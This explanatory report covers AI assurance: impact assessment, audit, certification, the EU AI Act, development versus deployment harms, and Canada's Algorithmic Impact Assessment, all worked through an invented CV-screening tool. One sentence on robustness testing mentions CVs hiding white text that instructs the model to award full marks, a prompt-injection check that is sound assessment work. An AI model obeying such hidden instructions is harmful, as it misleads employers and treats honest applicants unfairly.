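# AI assurance: impact assessment, audit, certification, and the harms of developing and deploying AI

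## What is AI assurance, and what is it meant to show?

AI assurance is the set of procedures that produce and communicate evidence about whether an AI system, or the organisation behind it, meets stated criteria. The main procedures are impact assessment, audit and certification. Developers use them on their own systems, buyers use them on systems they are considering, and specialist firms use them on other people's systems for a fee. *The case for a broader approach to AI assurance* (Thomas, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) describes the purpose as providing evidence that a system is legal, ethical and technically robust. It lists the United States, the European Union, China, Singapore, Russia, India and the United Kingdom among the governments that require or encourage such work. The British government hopes to develop AI assurance as an industry. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*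 (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025) puts the national market at over 524 companies, worth about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024.

MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, defines assurance differently in *The AI Assurance Landscape* (2025), as a process for "discovering, assessing, and managing risk" throughout a system's life. The two definitions overlap a good deal, but they differ on what counts as success when someone finds a fault. Managing risk succeeds once somebody fixes the fault, whereas gathering evidence succeeds once the buyer knows about it.

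### From a claim to someone who relies on it

In an invented example with four parties, a large AI company trains a language model and sells access to it. A small software firm uses the model to build a CV-screening tool, which scores each CV from 0 to 100 against a job advertisement. A supermarket chain buys the tool, and its recruiters read only the top-scoring fifth of the applications for each job. The people affected are the applicants, most of whom will never learn that their CVs were scored.

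Suppose the tool maker claims to the employer that the tool does not mark people down for having a South Asian name. The claim needs a criterion, for example that average scores may differ by no more than one point across 1,000 pairs of CVs that are identical except for the name. The evidence is the 2,000 scores. *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021), by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government body, traces this kind of test to social-science research on discrimination. Somebody then has to judge whether the CVs resemble the ones the supermarket receives, whether 1,000 pairs are enough, and whether an average gap of 0.8 points hides a gap of six points for one kind of job. Finally, a report goes to someone who will rely on it, here the employer's head of recruitment.

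Any of these steps can fail while the others hold. If the tool maker tested CVs for office jobs, the scores, though sound evidence for those jobs, are poor evidence about night shifts in a warehouse. If the findings go only to the tool maker's managers, the employer still has only the tool maker's word. CDEI's *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021) calls the first difficulty an information problem (finding out whether a system deserves trust) and the second a communication problem (getting the answer, at the right level of detail, to whoever needs it).

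AI assurance aims to produce trust that the system deserves. An employer can take on an unseen risk by trusting a bad tool, or lose the benefit of a good one by refusing it. NTIA's *Glossary of terms*, from the US telecommunications agency, similarly describes assurance as providing "justified confidence". An assurance procedure is therefore worth paying for only if it can produce a negative result. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the two international standards organisations' vocabulary of testing and certification, states in a note that the process may show that the thing examined fails its requirements.

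### Origins, and the British roadmaps

The model for AI assurance comes largely from accounting. Accountants specify five elements for an assurance engagement, and CDEI adopted them as a model for AI. There must be three parties: one responsible for the subject, a practitioner who examines it, and a user of the findings. The subject must allow consistent measurement, the criteria must be suitable, the evidence must be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality, and the practitioner must reach a conclusion. Company accounts meet these requirements fairly easily because accountants and legislators settled long ago what a proper balance sheet looks like. With AI, the first difficulty tends to be the criteria. Esther Mallowah of ICAEW, the accountants' professional body, argues in *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (ICAEW, 2025) that practitioners can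 apply the general assurance standard ISAE 3000 to AI, though she leaves open whether it is enough.

Safety engineers developed something similar separately. A manufacturer of control systems for aircraft or power stations has to convince a regulator that a system is safe before anything has gone wrong. It does this with an assurance case, a document that makes a main claim (that the system is "acceptably safe to operate"), supports it with narrower claims, and backs each of those with tests or analyses. In *Ethical Assurance*, Burr and Leslie (2021) describe a notation for drawing such cases that was developed at the University of York in the 1990s. The engineer states the goal and its context, chooses a strategy for arguing it, sets out the argument, and only then attaches evidence, so a critic can identify which step is weak.

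Burr and Leslie want to put fairness or explainability at the top of the diagram instead of safety. The diagram still works reasonably well, but the evidence for the bottom row is harder to find because there are agreed tests for metal fatigue and none for fairness.

In December 2021 CDEI set out a plan to turn these traditions into an AI assurance industry, with a "thriving and effective" ecosystem within five years, by December 2026. A market exists, but in September 2026 the technology trade body techUK reported in *One year on* (2026) that there was still no agreed framework of competencies or professional body to uphold standards, and that career paths were unclear.

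In its September 2025 roadmap, DSIT tried to address this for third-party firms, which examine systems they neither made nor bought. A law-firm summary, Bourne and Leader's *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance*, lists the obstacles DSIT found: uncertain quality, too few qualified people, poor access to information (which companies that deploy AI may be reluctant to share), and little joint research. To improve quality, DSIT considered certifying the people who do assurance, certifying the processes they use, or accrediting the firms. ICAEW notes that process certification can be expensive for small firms, and that both it and accreditation need technical standards, which are still few or hard to set. DSIT chose to start by certifying people.

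Later steps have been modest. In January 2026 the government put £10.5 million into a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory (Horton, 2026, *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*). In June the government launched an AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, led by BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, for an initial term of one year. In *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, BCS promises a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics and a statement of what information assurers need, all within that year. *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (Buckley, 2026), published on 30 November, covers essential services such as energy and water. Buckley observes that most of these organisations buy AI rather than build it, so the purchase is a natural time to demand evidence. The supermarket in the hiring example is also a buyer and could demand evidence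 at the same stage.

The growth forecasts for AI assurance deserve little weight because they conflict. DSIT forecasts £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) gives nearly the same figure for 2030. In BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, a techUK director refers to sixfold growth over a decade, but DSIT's numbers imply more than eighteenfold growth.

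### Lawful, ethical, robust

The three claims go back to April 2019, when the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission, published *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The group wrote that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and added seven requirements, which range from human oversight and privacy to environmental well-being. In July 2020 it turned these requirements into a checklist that developers and deployers could use to assess themselves. Thomas and colleagues use nearly the same phrase, but leave out the group's point that robustness should take account of a system's social environment as well as its engineering.

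Legality has the clearest criterion because a legislature has already written it. An assessor of the hiring tool can ask whether the employer had a legal basis for processing the CVs and whether the scores put a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage. Lawyers will disagree about the answers, but they usually agree on which legal texts apply.

Assessing robustness requires measurement. An assessor can test whether a model gives the same CV the same score on different days, and whether the score changes if an applicant uses a different font or hides white text instructing the model to award full marks. The assessor chooses a quantity to measure, a threshold and a set of test cases, and gets a number. CDEI places assurance techniques on a spectrum, from performance testing and mathematical proof for things that can be measured objectively to impact assessment for uncertain future harms.

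Ethics differs from both because somebody must first choose the value. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job that requires a forklift licence, and 300 of the men but only 100 of the women have one. A tool that shortlists those 400 treats every qualified person alike, but it shortlists 30 per cent of the men and 10 per cent of the women. To shortlist 20 per cent of each group instead, the tool would have to drop 100 qualified men and add 100 women without a licence. Researchers call the first standard equal opportunity and the second demographic parity. Both have defenders, and an auditor can measure both, but the employer must still choose which one to adopt. CDEI doubted that any single concept of fairness would be accepted everywhere.

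A tool can therefore meet one of these claims and fail another. It may give stable scores and still break the law if those scores depend on a stand-in for age, such as the year on a school certificate. Another tool may be lawful but unreliable. If a score moves ten points when the sections of a CV change order, the employer is choosing people arbitrarily, but discrimination law may give applicants no remedy if the noise affects all groups equally. A tool maker that collects applicants' ethnicity to check for bias is doing what many ethicists would want, but it may breach data protection law if it has no legal ground for holding the data. A tool could also pass all these tests while depending on mining or data work that few people would defend, and Thomas and colleagues object to leaving this out. Calling a system "trustworthy" without stating a claim or criterion therefore gives a buyer almost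 nothing to rely on.

### Assessment, audit, certification, accreditation

People in the field use these words loosely. *AI assurance?* (2023), a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, found no common vocabulary for assessing AI risks. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the UK Accreditation Service might "certify" assurance firms, but standards professionals would say "accredit". The distinctions are still worth keeping, because a buyer who asks for one procedure and receives another may not learn what they wanted to know.

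| Procedure | Question | Usual timing | In the hiring example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Whom might this harm, and what will the organisation do about it? | Before use | The employer works out which applicants could lose out and plans safeguards |
| Audit | How far does this meet criteria fixed beforehand? | Often after release | An examiner runs the paired CVs and reports the gap |
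| Certification | Will an outside body formally state that this meets a standard? | After a review of evidence | A certification body attests to the tool maker's way of managing risk |
| Accreditation | Is the certifying or testing body competent? | Before others rely on its work | The national accreditation body examines the certification body |

CDEI calls the last of these "checking the checkers". Conformity assessment is any demonstration that something meets specified requirements; in product law it usually refers to the procedure a maker must complete before sale. Gaia-X, a European data-sharing project, reproduces the ISO/IEC definitions. Its *Certification* limits the term to statements by third parties, and under the definition in its *Attestation*, such a statement does not in itself give any legal guarantee.

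CDEI also divided the procedures into two families. Compliance assurance compares a system with an existing standard and needs an independent third party. Risk assurance is an open-ended investigation of how a system works and what it might do, and an insider with good judgement may be able to carry it out. The paired-CV test could belong to either family. It checks compliance if testers compare the result with a one-point limit fixed in advance, and explores a risk if they run it to find out how the system behaves. CDEI complained that people kept using impact assessments to settle compliance, and audits to discover risks that no standard had yet described.

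ISO and IEC classify the people who do the work by their interest in the result. In first-party work, the supplier does the examining, as when the tool maker tests its own tool. In second-party work, someone with a user's interest does it, such as the employer before it signs the contract. A third party is independent of the supplier and has no user's interest. A consultant who tests the tool on the tool maker's behalf and under its control still counts as a first party. Consumer groups and some regulators count as second parties because they represent users. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser definition, in which a third party is anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, this includes a colleague from another department.

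The same paper treats audit as a large part of assurance but not the whole of it, which is a disputed point. Kim and colleagues see audits as punitive and focused on outcomes, mostly after deployment. In their view, assurance also examines the process, continues through the system's life and is meant to improve it. Their prototype includes a chart of who is responsible at each stage, interviews with the people involved, a grid for grading the system against good practice, and a report with recommendations. They tried it on a document-tagging tool in a private firm and a housing-assistance tool in a public agency. They did not try to show that good process causes good outcomes, which they took as a widely accepted premise. A high grade for process alone is therefore weak evidence about the scores applicants will get.

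Others use "audit" more widely, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Some researchers apply it to examinations that run through the whole life of a system, and under the ISO/IEC definition an auditor may examine a process or a management system as well as a product. Kim and colleagues chose their terms partly because they wanted a word that suggested voluntary improvement. That is a fair reason to choose a label for promotional material, but in a definition the friendlier word makes it easier to miss that an examiner who spends months helping a tool maker improve its tool will later be judging the results of that advice. It seems better to let "audit" cover examinations of process or outcome, and to keep "assurance" for the larger activity.

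### The EU AI Act

In Europe, several of these procedures are becoming legal duties under the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and sorts AI by risk. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring. It sets heavy duties for high-risk systems, including tools for screening job applicants, requires disclosure for some others, such as chatbots, and leaves most of the rest alone. General-purpose models have their own rules. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and supplies it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it in its work. In the hiring example, the model company is the provider of a general-purpose model, the tool maker is the provider of a high-risk system, and the employer is the deployer. The tool maker will have to complete a conformity assessment before sale, but the Act lets makers of hiring tools do this themselves, without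 an outside body. The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. The high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July. The new dates it gives are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules. Until December 2027, the supermarket can buy its screening tool without any conformity assessment under the Act.

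## Where is the line between development harms and deployment harms?

Development harms come from making an AI system, whether or not anyone releases it, while deployment harms emerge when the system is used or afterwards. Once the Act requires a conformity assessment of the hiring tool, the assessor will examine a finished product. By then a mine will have supplied metal for the chips, the model company will have collected text for training, and poorly paid workers may have spent months grading the model's output. Any of these steps can harm people. Most assurance concerns deployment harms, so it matters where the line is drawn. Researchers and legislators have drawn it in different places.

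### The nine-cell map

Thomas and colleagues map AI harms by three stages of the supply chain and three levels at which harm can occur. The table gives one example for each of the nine combinations.

| | Resource extraction | Resource processing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | A mine operator exploits a miner | A firm processes someone's photographs without consent | A chatbot manipulates a user's behaviour |
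| Collective | A mining company takes over land that an indigenous community relies on | Analysts combine records and expose private facts about a whole neighbourhood | A scoring tool discriminates against an ethnic group |
| Societal | Mining destroys habitats and reduces biodiversity | Training a model causes carbon emissions | AI widens existing inequalities |

The hiring tool illustrates the levels. An applicant who loses a job because of her surname suffers an individual harm. If the tool marks down everyone with a South Asian surname, the harm is also collective, because people lose out as members of a group. Thomas and colleagues reserve "societal" for larger populations that share a territory, a political authority and a set of norms. The harm would be societal if most large employers in a country bought the same tool and some groups then struggled to find any work at all. As this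 example suggests, the levels overlap, and Thomas and colleagues offer the map only as a simple heuristic.

"Resource" here includes data as well as ore. Thomas and colleagues list data theft and exploitative labour under extraction, and chemical waste and the emissions from training a model under processing. Roughly, extraction takes something from the ground or from people, such as cobalt, novels or face images, and processing turns it into a chip, a labelled dataset or a trained model. Both stages count as development because they contribute to a system that nobody can use yet, so their harms occur even if the company cancels the launch.

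Some harms are hard to assign to a single stage. Thomas and colleagues list institutionalised labour exploitation at all three stages, and they put the exploitation of gig workers under deployment. But most data workers, who label and check the material that AI systems learn from, are also a kind of gig worker. Tubaro (2025) reports in *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* that they mostly work through digital platforms that treat them as independent providers. The exploitation of someone who labels images through such a platform could therefore count as a development harm or a deployment harm.

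### Cause, harm and use

Sorting harms into "before" and "after" release treats three separate questions as one: when the cause occurred, when people feel the harm, and whether the harm depends on anyone using the system.

Suppose the tool maker tunes its tool in March on ten years of hiring decisions from a warehouse firm whose managers mostly picked men. The tool goes on sale in September, and in November it gives a qualified woman a score so low that no recruiter opens her CV. The cause of this harm dates from March, but the harm would not have happened if the tool maker had gone bankrupt in August. Now suppose the model company also paid a worker in March to label violent text so that the model would learn to avoid it. If the text gives the worker nightmares, the harm begins in March and may last for years, and cancelling the product in August would not undo it.

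The next table sorts these two cases and four others.

| Case | When does the cause occur? | When do people feel the harm? | Does it depend on use? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased training data | Before release | After release | Yes | Deployment harm with a cause in development |
| Data worker disturbed by violent text | Before release | During the work, and perhaps for years | No | Development harm |
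| Emissions from training | Before release | Over decades | No | Development harm |
| Emissions from use | Each time someone uses the system | Over decades | Yes | Deployment harm |
| Feedback labour that continues after release | After release | During the work, and perhaps for years | Sometimes | Development harm if the work changes the model |
| Dangerous model used only inside its maker | During training and internal use | Possibly before any release | Yes, on use by staff | Deployment harm without a release |

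The emissions from training a model stay the same however many people use it, while the emissions from use rise with every question. This difference is useful for separating development harms from deployment harms because carbon dioxide from both sources warms the atmosphere for decades, so the date of the harm can't distinguish them.

Hardware is harder to divide between development and deployment. Tubaro cites an analysis by Adrien Berthelot and co-authors of a web-based generative AI service. They found that running it for one year required as much metal and mineral as making 5,659 smartphones, almost entirely because of users' equipment and the web servers. At least for that service, much of the mining that the nine-cell map places at the start of the chain supported use. Some mining for AI must also happen long after release, as users and data centres replace their machines.

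Feedback labour is similarly hard to classify. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, workers grade or compare a model's answers, and the company uses their judgements to adjust the model. Thomas and colleagues discuss this work among the supply-chain harms, but also describe it as essential to maintaining systems already in use. Tubaro distinguishes three kinds of data work. In "preparation", workers record, transcribe and label data before training. In "verification", they check what a model produces. In "impersonation", they step in for an algorithm that cannot handle an unusual case. It would be impersonation, for example, if the hiring tool failed to read a scanned CV and passed it to a worker abroad who typed it out.

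The same person might do all three jobs in one week, for the same pay, so drawing the line at the release date separates work that belongs together. It seems better to draw it by what the work is for. Grading answers so that the company can change the model is part of making it, even when the model has been on sale for a year. Typing out the CV is part of running the tool, because it happens only when someone uses the tool. Any harm to the typist is therefore a deployment harm, although testing the applicants' scores would never reveal it.

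The dangerous model inside its maker is the reverse case, because people use the system before its release. They can do so for a long time. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before it was available to the public. If staff let an unreleased model rewrite the company's security software, and it introduces a flaw that lets criminals steal customers' records, the model's use has harmed those customers even though the company never released it. None of the examples on the nine-cell map covers this case.

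For assurance, the most important of these questions is probably whether a harm depends on use, because the answer determines what a check before release can still prevent. An assessor who finds the bias in August can prevent harm to the November applicant. The violent text, however, affected the data worker five months before that check, so the assessor can at best help her now and protect the next person. The date of the cause still matters for repairs, since the tool maker can fix the bias properly only by going back to the March data.

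### The label in the MIT AI Risk Repository

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a project based at MIT, collected 1,612 descriptions of risk from 65 earlier documents. It labelled most of them by who or what causes the risk, whether anyone intends it, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. The timing label is adapted from a 2016 taxonomy by Roman Yampolskiy, which did not define deployment, so the repository counts a product as deployed when end users, and not just developers, are using it. The project's current page, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (MIT AI Risk Initiative), lists over 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks and keeps the same timing categories.

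This label does not separate the cause from the harm. One of Slattery and colleagues' examples of a pre-deployment risk is a vulnerability caused by a coding error, which an attacker might exploit only years later. The people who assigned the labels also followed each document's presentation of a risk instead of interpreting it. A document about unrepresentative training data could therefore get one label and a document about unfair rejections the other, even if both concerned the woman in the warehouse example.

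About a quarter of the risks have neither label and are classed as "Other", either because they had no clear time of occurrence or because they occur both before and after deployment. Slattery and colleagues give the example of the electricity, cooling water and rare metals that generative models need. Thomas and colleagues put emissions from training and emissions from use in separate cells, whereas the MIT database may group them under "Other".

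The label is broad enough to include the data worker's nightmares, provided that some document in the collection describes them, and it does not depend on a sale or any legal duty. It works badly for the dangerous internal model. If only developers use the model, the risk is "pre-deployment", the same category as a flawed dataset. If the company's lawyers and recruiters use it too, the definition does not settle whether they are end users. This is tolerable in a catalogue, where readers can look up the original wording, but an assessor who used the label to decide what to examine, and when, could make serious mistakes.

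### The line in the EU AI Act

The line matters more in the AI Act, because it determines when companies have legal duties. *Article 3*, the European Commission's official page of the Act's definitions, describes the two events that matter most. A company places a system or a general-purpose model on the market when it first supplies it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. A company puts a system into service when it supplies the system to a deployer for first use, or "for own use in the Union". The supermarket would therefore come under the Act if it built its own CV-screening tool, even without selling anything. The Commission says in its guidance on the Act's scope that research, development and prototyping before release fall outside the Act.

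The Act has two separate exclusions for research, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a system or model before it reaches the market or goes into service. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The Act's explanatory text, available at artificialintelligenceact.eu, justifies both exclusions by the need to support innovation and respect the freedom of science.

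Pistillo explains that the Article 2(8) exemption covers work on a model before deployment, so it stops protecting the company once deployment begins. The Article 2(6) exemption covers a model that is itself a research instrument, and can apply for as long as people use it, but only if science is the model's sole purpose. This excludes a general-purpose model that is also useful in a laboratory, as well as a system for product-oriented research once the company has put it into service.

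The Act does not define "scientific", so Pistillo turns to REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals, which also treats scientific research differently from research aimed at products. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product research can extend to a pilot plant or full-scale production. Pistillo derives two tests for scientific research from this, scale and purpose. Training a small model to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour would pass both. Work on making better use of a company's AI chips would count as product research.

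Pistillo also sets out the difficulties. Scale is a poor guide, because the Large Hadron Collider is enormous and plainly scientific, and EU data protection law describes scientific research without mentioning scale. Purpose alone is also a poor guide, because a general discovery about how models learn may end up in next year's product. The analogy helps with easy cases, but it offers no equivalent of the one-tonne limit for AI, so a company with a large and partly commercial research programme would still have to guess where the line falls.

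Researchers can also cross the line without noticing. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that ordinary ways of publishing research can trigger the Act, and that the Act's duties apply in many more cases than the AI community realises. The exclusion in Article 2(8) also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so a tool maker that tried an unfinished tool on 500 real applicants could not rely on it. Even where the exclusion applies, other EU law remains in force, including data protection law.

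The European Union's Digital Omnibus amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), leaves both research exclusions and the definitions of the two triggers unchanged. Its new ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent also distinguishes development from deployment. The ban covers selling such systems, putting them into service and using them, but according to the regulation's explanatory text, it should not prevent providers from developing the technical capability.

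A duty that starts at release can still make a company re-examine its development work. The amending regulation notes that providers of high-risk systems must have ways of detecting, preventing and correcting bias, which would mean the tool maker going back to its March data. Pistillo points out that providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk over the model's whole life, including before release. These duties mainly address problems in development that could cause harm later, and do much less for people harmed by development itself. For example, the Act's definition of a "serious incident" covers serious harm to someone's health only if an incident or malfunction of an AI system leads to it. A data worker's nightmares would hardly qualify, because the system need not have malfunctioned and may not even have existed yet. A company that trained a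 huge model and then abandoned it would never reach either trigger, whatever the training had done to the workers or the local water supply.

It is unsettled whether the Act covers a dangerous model kept inside the company that made it. The words "for own use" suggest that the Act covers systems used internally, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. Pistillo argues that most internal use is probably covered but calls the question open.

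Tubaro's "dual footprint" combines the environmental and social effects of producing and using AI, without dividing them at release, and links them to the places and people that bear them. One of her two case studies follows raw materials from Madagascar to Japan and South Korea, and data work from Madagascar to France. This approach covers the data worker, the mine and the typist without having to settle when each harm occurred. It helps little with the biased score, because it concerns the resources that go into AI and not the decisions that come out. An assessor still needs to distinguish making AI from using it to know which harms a check before release could prevent.

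### The hiring example

In the hiring example, the nightmares of the worker who labelled violent text and the emissions from training the language model are development harms. The supermarket had no part in either, though its payments may help to fund the next model. The woman's low score in November is a deployment harm, even though the tool maker's choice of data caused it. Under the AI Act, the tool maker's duties will apply to the finished tool and will require it to look for that bias, but not to find out how the model company treated its data workers.

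The tool maker might use the tool to choose its own staff for six months before selling it. An applicant whom the tool unfairly rejected in that period would have suffered a deployment harm before release. In the MIT database, the label would depend on whether the tool maker's recruiters count as end users or as developers. Under the Act, this is more clearly a deployment harm, because the company has put the system into service for its own use.

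The tool maker might also keep the CVs of the supermarket's applicants, without telling the applicants, to train a second version. It would be collecting the CVs after the first version's release but at the start of the second version's development, where this counts as extraction of raw material. If an auditor later found the first version unfair and the supermarket cancelled its contract, the next applicants would not receive biased scores, but the tool maker would still have the CVs.

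## How does an AI impact assessment work, and which harms does it reach?

Organisations usually carry out an impact assessment before anyone uses the system, while they can still change the design or cancel the purchase. An assessor can also examine earlier stages of the supply chain, such as data work and mining, but few official forms require it.

### The steps

Suppose the employer in the hiring example is a Canadian federal department instead of a supermarket. It wants to buy the CV-screening tool to fill warehouse jobs, and expects 10,000 applications a year.

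Officials must first decide whether a system needs an assessment. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Rules on Impact Assessment of ADMSs Used by Public Administration* use two lists for this screening, one of systems that always need an assessment and one of systems that do not. The next steps are scoping, expert audit and publication, and the assessment is repeated later.

The team then describes the tool's inputs and outputs, and who acts on the outputs. It identifies the people affected, who include the applicants, the recruiters and perhaps the people whose old CVs were used to train the tool. It lists and rates the ways each group could lose out.

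Assessors often rate likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. Suppose the tool garbles CVs laid out in two columns, which make up 2 per cent of those it receives. This will almost certainly harm about 200 applicants a year, but they can apply elsewhere, so the team rates it 5 for likelihood and 2 for severity, which gives 10. A leak of all 10,000 CVs is unlikely but irreversible, so the team rates it 2 for likelihood and 5 for severity, which also gives 10. The scores help the team decide what to discuss first, but equal scores do not mean that the harms are equally bad or need similar remedies.

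To prevent garbled CVs, the department could replace uploads with a web form. It could also have recruiters read 200 randomly chosen low-scoring applications a month to catch errors that nobody predicted. A senior official then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and must be free to refuse the purchase. The department publishes the result and repeats the assessment on a schedule, or sooner if the model company replaces the underlying model.

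The harms the team can find depend largely on how it first describes the system. If the description begins with the purchase, the team will not list the worker who labelled violent text among the people affected, and no later step is likely to add her.

### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canadian federal departments follow these steps through a scored questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The May 2026 version has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. Departments complete it at the start of design and again before launch, and publish the final results.

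The answers about risk add up to a raw impact score. The secretariat gives the maximum score for each area but not the points for each answer, so the hiring tool's scores in the last column below are invented.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum score | Hiring tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 8 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 27 |
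| Data | 16 | 55 | 34 |
| Total | 65 | 169 | 88 |

The tool has a raw score of 88 out of 169 points, or 52.1 per cent, which puts it at Level III. The department can earn up to 77 more points for its answers about mitigation, which are counted separately. If it earns at least 80 per cent of these, or 62 points, the secretariat's formula takes 15 per cent off the raw score. The current score is then 0.85 × 88 = 74.8, or 44.3 per cent of the maximum, and the tool drops to Level II. With 61 mitigation points, the department gets no deduction and the tool stays at Level III.

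The level determines what the department must do next. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets these duties, shown here in their 2024 wording.

| | Level I: little or no impact | Level II: moderate | Level III: high | Level IV: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
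| Notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
| Final decision | The system may decide | The system may decide | A human must decide | A human must decide |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

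At Level I, the department publishes a general explanation of common results, while at higher levels it must explain each refusal to the person affected.

With 61 mitigation points, then, the department needs a human to make each final decision and approval from its deputy head, its most senior civil servant. A 62nd point removes both requirements. This matters a good deal here because recruiters read only the top-scoring fifth of applications, so the score in effect decides the outcome for the other 8,000 applicants.

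The deduction changes the level only for projects just above a boundary. Between Levels II and III, that means raw scores from about 86 to 99. A more general weakness is that the mitigation points need not relate to the risks that raised the score. A department can earn many of them with audit trails, access controls and change logs, none of which helps someone whose CV the tool misread. Consultation is worth at most 10 points, so a department could score 67, well above the threshold, without consulting anyone.

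The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is prudent for mitigation questions, since a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but perverse for risk questions. A department that never asked its supplier about the training data gets a lower risk score than one that asked and learned something worrying. The World Privacy Forum (2024) reports that the team in charge of the questionnaire calls it a work in progress.

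### The secretariat's own hiring tool

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has also completed the questionnaire for a hiring tool. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* cover a pilot of Knockri, a commercial product, with about 350 candidates for administrative and executive jobs. Knockri transcribes a candidate's recorded interview answers, identifies the work-related behaviours mentioned in them, and calculates what percentage of a prepared list the candidate covered. The pilot had a raw score of 33 under an older version of the questionnaire, which used a different scale from the current one. The deduction cut this to 28, at Level I. The same proportional deduction cut the score of a Public Services and Procurement Canada system from 54 to 46, at Level II.

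Some of the secretariat's answers are hard to accept. Staff wrote that the decisions would have little or no effect on individuals' economic interests, partly because the number of vacancies stays the same however the government chooses among candidates. That holds for the candidates as a group, but the decisions do affect the economic interests of almost every individual candidate. Staff also answered that the system would not use personal information as input, although the input consists of recordings of candidates' voices, which they call personal information elsewhere in the same document. The secretariat assessed the pilot's privacy risks separately in its *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary for Using Artificial Intelligence to Automate Candidate Evaluations*.

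Level I did not require peer review, notice to candidates or a human decision. The secretariat still planned for a human resources adviser to review every candidate, and it offered an in-person alternative and a way to challenge results. Level I did not oblige it to keep these extra safeguards.

The assessment barely touched the harms of developing AI. Staff had to state who had collected the training data, and their answer, a foreign government or non-government third party, added four points. They did not have to find out how that party had obtained the data, or whether anyone had agreed or been paid. A question about the decision's effects on ecosystems added one point, with the explanation that hiring decisions presumably have little environmental effect. The model's electricity use never came up, because the question covered only the decision. The only question about effects on workers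 concerned the department's own staff. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) makes a similar criticism of another completed Canadian assessment, for a tool that reads employee reviews. The questions about training data in that assessment covered only its general type.

### Other rules and methods

Article 27 of the EU AI Act will require some deployers of high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), a report by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, lists these deployers as public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. A public hospital that buys the hiring tool will have to carry out an assessment, but the supermarket will not, even if it screens many more applicants.

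The deployer must describe how it will use the system, how long and how often it will do so, which groups that use is likely to affect, and what could harm them. It must also set out its arrangements for human oversight and complaints, and send the results to the market surveillance authority, the regulator that polices products on sale. Like the Act's other duties for hiring tools, this one will apply from December 2027.

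ISO/IEC 42005:2025 is a voluntary international standard on impact assessment. In *Impact Matters!*, Züger, State and Winter (2026) say that it gives guidance on topics such as a system's purpose, foreseeable misuse and effects on people, but no concrete questions. Two firms could therefore both follow the standard and produce assessments that are hard to compare.

HUDERIA is the Council of Europe's method for assessing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council's committee on AI adopted it in November 2024 as non-binding guidance. Assessors analyse the context, consult the people affected, rate the risks and plan mitigations. They judge severity by how serious a harm is, how many people it affects and whether it is reversible, and they consider probability separately. In the hiring example, this would avoid giving two risks the same score of 10, and the leak would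 stand out because it is irreversible.

In the United States, White House budget office memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, requires federal agencies to assess "high-impact" AI, which roughly means AI whose output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. The assessment covers the AI's purpose and expected benefit, data quality, likely effects and costs. It also includes an independent review and ends with an official accepting the risk.

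| | Who must act | When | What becomes public | Labour, energy or origin of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's questionnaire | Federal departments | At the start of design and before launch | The final results | Who collected the data; the decision's effect on ecosystems |
| Article 27 | Public bodies and some private deployers | Before first use | A summary, in most cases, if the deployer is a public authority | No specific duty |
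| ISO/IEC 42005 | Nobody, unless a contract or policy requires it | The organisation chooses | The organisation chooses | Data is a topic, but there are no set questions |
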